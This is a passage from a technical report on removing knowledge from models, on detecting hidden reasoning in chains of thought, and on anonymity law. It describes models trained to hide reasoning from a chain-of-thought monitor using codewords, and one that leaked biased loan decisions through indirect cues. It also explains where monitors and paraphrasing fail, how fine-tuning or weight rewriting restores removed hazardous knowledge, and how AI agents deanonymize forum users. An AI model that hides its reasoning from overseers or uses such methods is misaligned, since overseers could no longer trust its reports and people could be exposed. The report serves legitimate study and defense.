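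Many other tests of unlearning are also short. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, reports that an ordinary method lost half its effect within 30 steps, while his own held for all 100 steps he tested. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU that reduces recovery on the WMDP questions. In its experiments on another benchmark, recovery still rose when the adversary had more of the removed data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even defences built to resist tampering have proved vulnerable, and that their developers trained each one against only a narrow class of attacks.

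### The cost of teaching a model that never knew

One measure of removal is the smallest amount of fine-tuning with which any adversary in the class can restore a capability to a stated level. This amount means little by itself, because fine-tuning also teaches models things they have never encountered. Deeb and Roger call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with using relearning time to distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge.

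The best baseline is a model with the same design and the same other training that never saw the material:

relative cost = cost of restoring the capability after removal / cost of teaching it to the never-exposed model

Suppose that restoring a capability to an unlearned model takes 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), and teaching it to a never-exposed model takes 30 million. The ratio is 0.1, so what removal left behind saves the adversary nine-tenths of the work. A ratio of 1 means that the adversary has no head start, and a higher ratio means that the developer has made the subject harder to learn than it is for a never-exposed model. Comparing the unlearned model with the original is much less informative, because the original needs no retraining and any delay looks like success. The birthday control in the 2024 experiment used the same baseline for individual facts, which a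 never-exposed model should not learn from any amount of training on other facts.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows why checking outputs cannot replace this comparison. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages. An adversary who only read outputs could hardly have distinguished them. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster.

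A third network, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, picked up Korean about as slowly as that model did. Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. The new network copies the old one's behaviour but none of its weights, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that the old one never expresses. Developers can therefore apply unlearning to a model first and then distil the result into a fresh network. In some of the experiments, networks made this way picked up the removed knowledge almost as slowly as ones trained on filtered data.

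Distilling into a fresh network takes about as much computation as training from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried mixing random noise into the unlearned model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. In the small experiments, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

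The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On the WMDP questions, the noisy method slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter model, but the model's general-knowledge score was about 4.9 percentage points lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

### Filtering the training data

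O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came close to building the never-exposed model at a larger scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more blocklist terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a final stage. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which let about half of them back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

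The researchers also had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can beat chance (25%) without knowing any biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance there.

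The main attack fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to the test. Earlier defences, applied after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as the comparison defences. One of those, circuit breaking, fine-tunes a model to scramble its representations of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly defeated it but did not improve the filtered models' scores. Since such articles cannot supply specialised facts, this is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that filtering had largely kept out.

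The 10,000 steps were the largest budget tested, not a limit on what an adversary can afford. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the update. The attack therefore needs about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, one chip would finish the attack in about nine hours, which would cost about $26 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The researchers' own attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The model's original training took about 1,800 times as much computation as the attack.

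O'Brien and colleagues accept that an adversary who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining suitable text to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That figure probably overstates the cost of the text, because it includes expert-written questions and the biology text came from published papers. But those papers are only a harmless proxy, and dangerous material may be much harder to obtain. The researchers say the relationship between the effort of collecting such data and its value to an adversary is not well understood.

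Filtering fails when the adversary puts the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the abstract that contained its answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read the facts that filtering had removed from their training. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

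This failure is less serious if the adversary could have understood the text without help. As the paper notes, a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. But a model may explain or combine documents that its user could not follow, and filtering does not prevent that.

### Making the subject harder to learn

A filtered model can learn the missing subject at the normal speed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make learning slower than that, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical documents from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which raised the model's loss on them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as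 an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

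With the filtered model as the never-exposed baseline, suppression reached a relative cost of about 20 in the largest model. This baseline is imperfect because the filter misses some medical text. Suppression did little harm to the prediction of general text but more to biology, the closest subject. Loss on biology questions rose about a third more than under filtering alone in the largest model, and at least twice as much in the two smallest.

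A relative cost of 20 still offers little protection because the baseline takes so little compute. By the same formula, 2.09 million tokens would occupy an H100 for about half a minute, compared with less than two seconds after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi state that every method reached the unfiltered model's loss and that the budgets are small in absolute terms. They trained each model from only one random start, so the trend with size needs confirmation.

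One of their side experiments shows again that performance at release is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a model needs to recover. The training software keeps running averages of past gradients, and the researchers tried sharing these between the ordinary and the reversed steps. In the 224-million-parameter model, this roughly tripled the initial damage to medical prediction but reduced the fine-tuning needed for recovery from 3.4 to 2.5 times the amount needed after filtering alone.

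Filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* but only 0.10 million in *DETER*. These results are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* fixed the amount of fine-tuning and tested knowledge of specialised facts, while *DETER* fixed a level of text prediction and counted the tokens needed to reach it. A model can probably get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and layout, long before it learns many facts. The target in *DETER* was also easier to reach because the unfiltered model had seen only about 20 billion tokens and had limited medical knowledge. The two figures cannot be converted into each other, and the 20-fold gain in *DETER* does not imply that suppression would extend the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* to 6 billion tokens.

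### The same outputs from different weights

Relearning cost has a further complication, because two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an example with two weights, a and b. The model receives x, which is +1 or −1, and outputs a × b × x. The adversary wants the output to equal x, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradients are

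for a: (ab − 1) × b

for b: (ab − 1) × a

If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about x. But the gradient for a is −1, so a single step of size 1 raises a to 1 and makes the model perfect. If both weights are zero, the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero, so gradient-based training never changes the weights. Statistical independence between the output and the secret therefore sets no minimum on how much training it takes to relearn the secret.

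An adversary can exploit this by rewriting a model's weights so that it learns faster but its outputs stay the same. This needs no data or training. Rosati and colleagues tried it on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. After 293 training updates, the original filtered model answered 45.3% of held-out questions correctly and the unfiltered one 60.0%. The rewritten filtered model reached 54.0%, closing more than half of the gap. A different rewriting slowed the unfiltered model's learning so much that it did worse than the original filtered one.

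The researchers suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once rewriting is considered. Their experiment is too small to establish this, since it ran for 293 updates instead of 10,000 and its results varied by several points between three runs. The rewritten filtered model still finished behind on held-out questions. An adversary would also look for the fastest form of the unfiltered model and the never-exposed baseline. A fair comparison of how hard the models are to attack therefore needs the fastest known attack on each, including any rewriting that takes almost no effort.

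## Reasoning hidden from a chain-of-thought monitor

Many language models write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. In the removal game, the monitor is the adversary, and the monitored model is in the defender's position because it produces the text and might hide information from the monitor. A developer who monitors an AI system wants this adversary to succeed, whereas the statisticians and developers in the earlier cases wanted theirs to fail.

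Sometimes a model leaves its real reasons out of the text altogether, so no reader can recover them from it. In steganographic reasoning, by contrast, the text contains reasoning that the model can use but the monitor cannot follow. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) that models learn such reasoning far less readily than they learn to pass hidden messages, although they did learn it in some settings. Nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model by September 2026.

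### The prisoners' problem

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. Gustavus Simmons posed the standard version of the problem in 1983, and *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) retells it. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they write to each other. If he detects a hidden message, even one he cannot decode, he puts both of them in solitary confinement.

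Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C(m) be the probability that Alice sends the letter m when she has nothing to hide, and P_S(m) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding a message. Her system is ε-secure if the relative entropy between these distributions is at most ε:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(m) × log₂[P_C(m) / P_S(m)] ≤ ε

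The sum runs over all possible letters. If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure, so even a warden with unlimited computing power can only guess. A larger ε still limits how well any test can work. For example, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1. The protection weakens with each letter, because relative entropy adds up over independent letters. After 100 such letters the total is 10 bits, and the guaranteed minimum chance of escaping detection falls to 2^(−10), or 0.1%.

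Hopper and his co-authors considered only wardens with limited time, and based their definition on computational indistinguishability. Their warden W can first draw samples of innocent text. He then submits messages of his own choice to a system that either hides them in text or ignores them and returns innocent text of the same length. He outputs 1 if he thinks the system is hiding messages. It is secure if, for every warden within fixed limits on time and on the number and length of his submissions,

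|P(W = 1 when the system hides messages) − P(W = 1 when it does not)| ≤ ε

Secure systems for hiding messages provably exist for any sufficiently varied kind of text, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography already depends on them. A monitor that examines only the text may therefore have no efficient way to detect a well-hidden message.

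### Why reasoning has no innocent sample

Both definitions compare suspicious text with innocent text. Cachin normally assumes that everyone knows the distribution of innocent text, while Hopper and colleagues assume that the warden can sample from it.

A wrong assumption about what innocent text looks like can make the definition meaningless. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted with a random key of the same length, which looks exactly like random bits. If innocent letters also consisted of random bits, this would be perfectly secure steganography, but no real warden would let such a letter through. Hopper and colleagues call the source of innocent samples the weakest point of their constructions in practice. Samples supplied by a person, for instance, may not be independent of one another.

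*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have no trusted examples to compare chains of thought against, whereas a warden could collect letters from prisoners he trusts. Ordinary reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods, so one model's text is a poor reference for another's. A developer also can't pick out innocent examples from the same model without already knowing which ones contain hidden reasoning.

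Some researchers instead use another language model to judge whether a chain of thought looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that hidden content can look entirely normal and that strange text can be harmless. For example, OpenAI's o3 model has used odd words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they were an attempt to encode information.

### Information measured by its usefulness

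Anwar and colleagues propose looking at how readers use a text. A model that hides reasoning presumably does so because the reasoning is useful, so the text should help a reader who can decode it more than a comparable reader who cannot.

An adapted form of V-information measures this help. V-information is how much a text improves the best prediction within a class V. The original version scores predictions by log loss, which depends on the probabilities that language models assign. These are hard to compare across models, partly because the models differ in style, and how often an answer is right usually matters more in monitoring. The adapted version therefore accepts any utility function u(z, c), which gives the value of the response c when the correct answer is z.

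Let Q be a question, Z its correct answer and X the chain of thought. The class V now contains decoders, which are rules for turning the available material into a response. The definitions are

U_V(Z | Q) = the supremum, over all d in V, of E[u(Z, d(Q))]

U_V(Z | Q, X) = the supremum, over all d in V, of E[u(Z, d(Q, X))]

I_V(X → Z | Q) = U_V(Z | Q, X) − U_V(Z | Q)

The supremum is the highest value that members of V can reach or approach. The last quantity, the utility-based V-information, is the gain from seeing the chain of thought as well as the question. It is ordinary V-information when the response is a set of probabilities and u is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

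Whether information counts as hidden can depend on the choice of utility. In the earlier example of two signs and their product, linear rules gain nothing under log loss but gain 0.25 when the utility is accuracy. That gain matters for a monitor that acts on yes-or-no judgements.

### The steganographic gap

An auditor compares two readers. The receiver is the reader who may know a private code. In the case of a chain of thought, the model is its own receiver, since it writes the text and then uses it to answer. The sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code. Write I_rec and I_sen for what each gains from the text. Then

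steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = (I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised version makes sense only if the receiver gains something from the text. When positive, it is the fraction of the text's value to the receiver that the sentinel cannot use.

An encrypted letter has a large gap even though a warden would immediately see that it is encrypted, so this definition covers reasoning that is obviously unintelligible as well as reasoning that looks innocent. The older statistical definition is the special case in which the readers must decide whether the text came from the innocent source.

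The gap also depends on how much the hidden content matters to the answer. It can be large when a single hidden bit decides the answer, and there is no gap if the hidden message is unrelated to the question, however long it is. The older definitions, by contrast, make a small amount of hidden information easier to protect.

To estimate the gap, the researchers gave each reader the same questions with and without the chain of thought and told it to answer immediately. This limited how much a reader could work out for itself, so any improvement probably came from the text. In one experiment they trained language models to follow a coin through a series of flips and say which side ended up on top. Some learned to use private codewords in their reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy readers gained from the text of the model with the most codewords.

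| Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew half of the codewords | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Knew none of them | 52 | about 4 | 0.92 |

For the sentinel with half of the codewords, the gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. The text raised the receiver's score by 52 points, and the sentinel could not obtain 29% of that gain. When the same model served as both receiver and sentinel, the gap was about zero, as expected.

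The receiver's gain of 52 points is slightly more than is possible under the definition. The question has two possible answers, so always giving the more common one is right at least half the time, and no text can add more than 50 points to that. Without the text, the model must have done slightly worse than this constant guess. The definition uses the best decoder in a class, but the researchers could measure only one model's responses to one prompt. The measured gap can therefore differ from the true one, although the error here is small.

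### What made the gap larger or smaller

The sentinel's prior knowledge accounts for the difference between the two rows of the table, but compute also mattered. In another version of the coin experiment, the researchers made the sentinel reason about the text until it had used a fixed number of tokens. As they raised this number, the gap shrank and the sentinel more often worked out explicitly what the codewords meant. A claim that a monitor cannot follow some reasoning must therefore include a limit on the monitor's thinking time, just as a claim about encryption must include a limit on the eavesdropper's computing time.

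The gap also depended on the question asked. The researchers obscured parts of some chains of thought but left the information needed for the final answer readable. When they asked for that answer, the gap stayed near zero. They had also inserted remarks into some texts, such as a statement that the model knew it was being evaluated. When they asked whether a text contained such a remark, the gap rose sharply as they obscured more of the text. An auditor who asked only for the final answer would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

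In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. The training data were biased, so the decisions depended on the applicant's nationality, but the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model learned to reveal the decision through other cues in the summary. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted the decision with about 88% accuracy after reading it. The gap between them was not positive, which is the correct result for cues that any capable reader can pick up.

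The normalised gap was −1.00 because the sentinel gained about 22 points and the receiver only 11. Both readers ended at 88%, so the sentinel must have started at about 66% and the receiver at about 77%. The receiver had less to learn from the text because it had been trained on such decisions, so the sentinel's larger gain does not mean that it interpreted the summaries better.

The same experiment included a question about nationality. The model had written its summaries differently for applicants of different nationalities, but neither reader could infer nationality from them, and the researchers recorded a gap of zero. This is weak evidence that the summaries concealed nationality, for the same reason that a failed probe is weak evidence: a classifier trained on labelled summaries might well have succeeded where a prompted language model did not. A gap of zero also does not make the model's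 reasoning acceptable, since the loan decisions were still discriminatory.

### Conditions and weak points

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method:

- The auditor can intercept the text and show it separately to both readers.
- The auditor can observe how each reader responds without causing irreversible harm, for example by running the test in an isolated environment.
- Any hidden content affects the responses before the test ends.

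Anwar and colleagues consider all three conditions satisfied when a developer audits a model's reasoning about a single request. The last condition is the hardest to check. If hidden content would affect only what the model does much later, it helps neither reader during the test, so the gap is zero. They regard this as the main weakness in their method's security.

The choice of sentinel can mislead the auditor in either direction. Suppose the receiver answers 80% of questions correctly without the text and 95% with it, while a weaker sentinel goes from 30% to 60%. The receiver gains 15 points and the sentinel 30, so the gap is negative, even if part of the text was in a code that the sentinel couldn't read. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps of this kind when they used a 3-billion-parameter model as the sentinel for a 14-billion-parameter one and obscured only a little of the text.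 The opposite error occurs when the sentinel can't follow reasoning that is difficult but not hidden, which makes the gap positive.

The researchers recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the most capable ones. But a generally more capable model isn't always a better sentinel. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write coded reasoning, sentinels based on the newer GPT-5 did worse than those based on GPT-4.1. They suggest that models from the same family may have similar tendencies that help with decoding, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards may have interfered.

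Ideally, the sentinel would be a copy of the monitored model that lacked only the code. A developer can't easily make one if the code developed during training. An earlier version would lack the code, but also every other ability that later training added. Tests of unlearning have a similar difficulty with the never-exposed model.

Even an unfamiliar style can inflate the gap in accuracy between the receiver and the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues trained a sentinel on ordinary loan summaries and then gave it longer, more analytical ones that carried a private signal. The sentinel was right only 48% of the time, compared with 100% for the receiver. When they asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. About a third of the gap therefore came from the sentinel's difficulty with the style.

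### Paraphrasing and retraining

Anthropic has reported a different test, which it applied to its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Anwar and colleagues, it was the only leading developer to have published an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning. The test looks for a code that the model picked up during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers. It works as follows:

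1. Collect chains of thought that led the trained model to correct answers, and have another model paraphrase them.
2. Take two copies of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. Fine-tune one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases.
3. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does as well as the copy trained on the original texts, the exact wording apparently did not matter, and the model probably did not depend on a code. If it does worse, the paraphrasing may have destroyed hidden reasoning.

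This test has two advantages over the steganographic gap. The problems supply the question, so the auditor does not need to guess what a model might be hiding. The two copies also start with the same abilities, so the auditor does not need to find a sentinel that matches the receiver.

The results of the paraphrasing test are harder to interpret. Equal performance could mean that the reasoning contained no hidden code, that a code survived the paraphrasing, or that the base model never learned to use the code from the examples. Worse performance could mean that the paraphrasing removed a code, removed legitimate reasoning steps, or produced text that is harder to learn from.

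Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step by planting six different private signals in loan summaries. A model trained to read each signal predicted the decision perfectly, while a reader without the signal could be right only about 70% of the time. A light paraphrase, based on the instructions published for the original test, did not fully remove five of the six signals. A heavier paraphrase removed more but damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one example, it changed an annual expense figure to a monthly one, which made the applicant's costs twelve times as high.

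To test whether such errors mattered, the researchers also paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no signal. Any change in a reader's accuracy on these summaries had to come from damage to the content.

| Summaries | Overall accuracy | Loans to accept | Loans to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

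The heavy paraphrase lowered overall accuracy by only three points, but the reader approved noticeably more bad loans because vague wording had replaced some of the unfavourable figures. A developer could mistake a similar drop in the retraining test for evidence of a hidden code.

These results show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a hidden signal, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers taught the signals to the models directly, and a code that emerged on its own during training might be less regular and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries may also offer more room for hidden signals than mathematical reasoning. The experiment covered only the paraphrasing step, so it does not show how the full retraining test would have turned out.

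Paraphrasing works better when the developer can measure its effect on both readers. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coded reasoning from the coin experiment. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. Without that penalty, it could have closed the gap by making the text useless to everyone. The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap, which a paraphraser trained only to preserve answers and support correct ones did not do. Most of the improvement came from making the text more useful to the sentinel. But it succeeded against a single known code and a single sentinel, and Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiment shows that success against the reader used in training may not carry over to another.

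The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals planted in loan summaries, ranging from 27 to 52 percentage points. The comparison favours this measure, though, because the researchers already knew that each signal concerned the loan decision and could ask about that. A developer auditing a new model would not know what to ask. Anwar and colleagues suggest asking a set of questions based on specific threats, and hope that later versions will need no question, for example by checking whether the two readers respond differently to a wide range of prompts about the same text. Such a check would also have to separate hidden information from ordinary differences in the readers' style and ability.

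## Anonymous data in European law and identification by language models

Researchers and developers chose the adversaries in the earlier cases, but European law specifies its own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information about a person whom someone can identify. It does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that holds only anonymous data needs no legal basis to use it and does not have to delete records on request. Whether the law covers a dataset therefore depends on who might try to identify the people in it and how much effort they would make.

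### The "reasonably likely" test

The GDPR's test for whether data is anonymous is in Recital 26, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the regulation. It covers all means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation that controls the data or by another person. That likelihood depends on factors such as the cost and time required, the technology available when the organisation uses the data, and technological developments.

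This adversary is much weaker than the one in differential privacy. It is also less precisely defined than the efficient adversary of cryptography, because the recital sets no budget, deadline or acceptable rate of success. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, added some detail in the 2016 Breyer case. flib.nl's *When do anonymized and pseudonymized data qualify as personal data?* explains that the court considered the risk negligible if the law prohibits identification or if it would take an excessive effort in time, cost and manpower.

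### The same comments in two organisations' hands

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. The SRB passed 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random 33-digit code. Only the SRB could use the codes to identify the commenters. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the EU in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025).

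The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data once they reached Deloitte. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that such coded data, known as pseudonymised data, are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". If the codes and other safeguards effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the authors, the comments can be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for the recipient.

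The SRB still lost on the main point. Its duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view. The SRB should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The dispute concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, so the findings apply to both.

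In terms of the removal game, the two organisations had the same release but different prior knowledge. However, the codes hid only the authors' names. A comment might also mention its author's job or investments. Whether a recipient could identify the author from such details would depend on its tools as well as its access to the codes.

### The Commission's narrower definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding this holder-by-holder approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a research firm that cannot decode them. The firm passes them to an insurer, which identifies the patients by comparing the records with its own claims. Under the Commission's text, the records would be personal data for the hospital and the insurer but not for the firm. The member states' draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations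 with the European Parliament* (June 2026), would make them personal data for the firm too, because the firm gave them to someone who could identify the patients.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", but Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), a group from eleven member states, objected when the Council first moved to drop it.

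In October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). The Commission's version therefore looks unlikely to become law, although the court's ruling stands.

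### When a language model counts as anonymous

A model trained on personal data may reveal some of them, so regulators have had to decide when the model itself is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, rejected a general answer and asked them to examine each case. The EDPB (2024) set two conditions, and a model must meet both:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
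- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

Both conditions take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* notes that these include membership inference. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* says the assessment should also allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A developer who offers only queries to a hosted model may therefore also have to consider an adversary who obtains the weights.

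The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so developers cannot simply convert it into a value of ε. A failed attack is also weak evidence of anonymity, for the same reason that a failed probe is weak evidence of removal. Differential privacy would give a regulator a proven limit, but the regulator would still have to decide how large a limit to accept.

### The motivated intruder

The UK kept Recital 26 after leaving the EU. To apply it, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a hypothetical "motivated intruder". In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO tells organisations to consider whether this intruder would succeed in identifying someone. The intruder is reasonably competent, has access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and may question people who know the target. The guidance lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious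 sources of information. The ICO has had the guidance under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

Organisations do not have to guard against purely hypothetical risks, but they should assume a stronger intruder if the data are valuable. Someone who wants financial records or confidential files may use specialist equipment or commit crimes to get them. Assuming an intruder who may break the law is in tension with the Breyer ruling, under which a legal ban can be enough to make identification unlikely. A ban deters a known recipient such as Deloitte, which has a reputation to lose and which regulators can find, much more than it deters a stranger who has downloaded a public file.

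The guidance also shows how data can stop being anonymous. In its example, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics about the participants in a programme. The authority provides them for three years but refuses in the fourth, because there are fewer participants, a high-profile event has given more people a reason to identify them, and press reports have made more information available. The first reason concerns the statistics themselves, while the other two concern the intruder's goal and prior knowledge.

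The ICO treats a correct guess as a disclosure only if the intruder has "a degree of certainty" that a record is about one person and not another, but its guidance gives no percentage.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

Researchers were identifying people from supposedly anonymous data long before language models existed. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, and researchers identified the records of known users by comparing the ratings with a public film database. A computer can compare ratings easily, but forum posts are harder because the clues are scattered through prose and someone has to read them. Pseudonymous accounts had therefore largely escaped such attacks, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

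Language models can read the posts and infer personal attributes from them. A few ordinary attributes can be enough to single someone out. For example, a model might infer that a person lives in a city of 500,000 residents, has a job that one resident in 200 has, belongs to an age group that includes one in eight, and has a hobby that one in 100 shares. If these traits are independent, only about three residents fit. But the chance of a mistake grows with each inference. If each of the four is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 52% of the time.

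The 2026 study tested identification itself. In one test, AI agents that can search the web on their own tried to find the real people behind profiles on Reddit and on Hacker News, a technology forum. They correctly identified between 25% and 67% of the people sought (recall), and between 70% and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct (precision). The agents took minutes, while a human investigator might take hours.

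The researchers also used language models to link accounts across sites, and compared the results with earlier methods. Both comparisons required a precision of 99%:

| Task | Recall, earlier methods | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| The same Reddit users across film forums | 0% | 2.8% |

For every 1,000 people sought in the first task, the language models would find 451 and name the wrong profile about five times. Their matches are far more certain than educated guesses. The second result is much weaker, probably because people reveal less about themselves when they discuss films than when they discuss their work. The anonymity of a set of posts can therefore depend heavily on its subject.

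These rates may not carry over to other people. Researchers can check a match only if they already know whose account it is, and those accounts may belong to people who are less careful than most. Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match. If someone applied the first method to 10,000 more accounts whose owners have no LinkedIn profile and wrongly matched 1% of them, the 100 extra errors would lower precision from 99% to 81%.

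The two conditions in Opinion 28/2024 would not prevent any of this, because they concern people in the model's training data. A model could reveal nothing about those people and still help a user identify the author of a post that was not in that data.

### Cheaper identification from unchanged data

A dataset's legal status can change if identifying people in it becomes cheaper, even if nobody edits the data. Suppose a forum published an archive of posts by 10,000 pseudonymous users in 2020, having concluded that identifying them would take too much work. An investigator who charged $50 an hour and spent three hours on each user would have cost $1.5 million. At an assumed price of $2 per user, an AI agent could go through the whole archive for $20,000.

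If the agent's recall and precision were both at the bottom of the ranges in the 2026 study, it would name about 3,570 people, about 2,500 of them correctly. Each correct name costs the price of one attempt divided by recall, which here is $2 / 0.25 = $8. With the 2.8% recall from the film forums, it would cost about $71. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why a low success rate does not protect people for long if each attempt is cheap.

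The archive might now be personal data, because Recital 26 takes account of technological developments. The ICO advises organisations to give a method of identification more weight as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective, and to repeat their assessment when new attacks appear. Taking the archive down would not retrieve existing copies, and an organisation that still held a copy might acquire GDPR duties without doing anything new with it.

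Cheap agents take the most protection from people in whom nobody had a particular interest. These people were safe because investigating thousands of strangers cost too much, and an agent can do that at a price a fraudster or an advertiser might pay. Agents make the least difference to people whom somebody already wanted to find. The ICO's examples of motivated intruders include stalkers, estranged partners and investigative journalists, and three hours of work would not deter many of them.

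### How strong an intruder the law should assume

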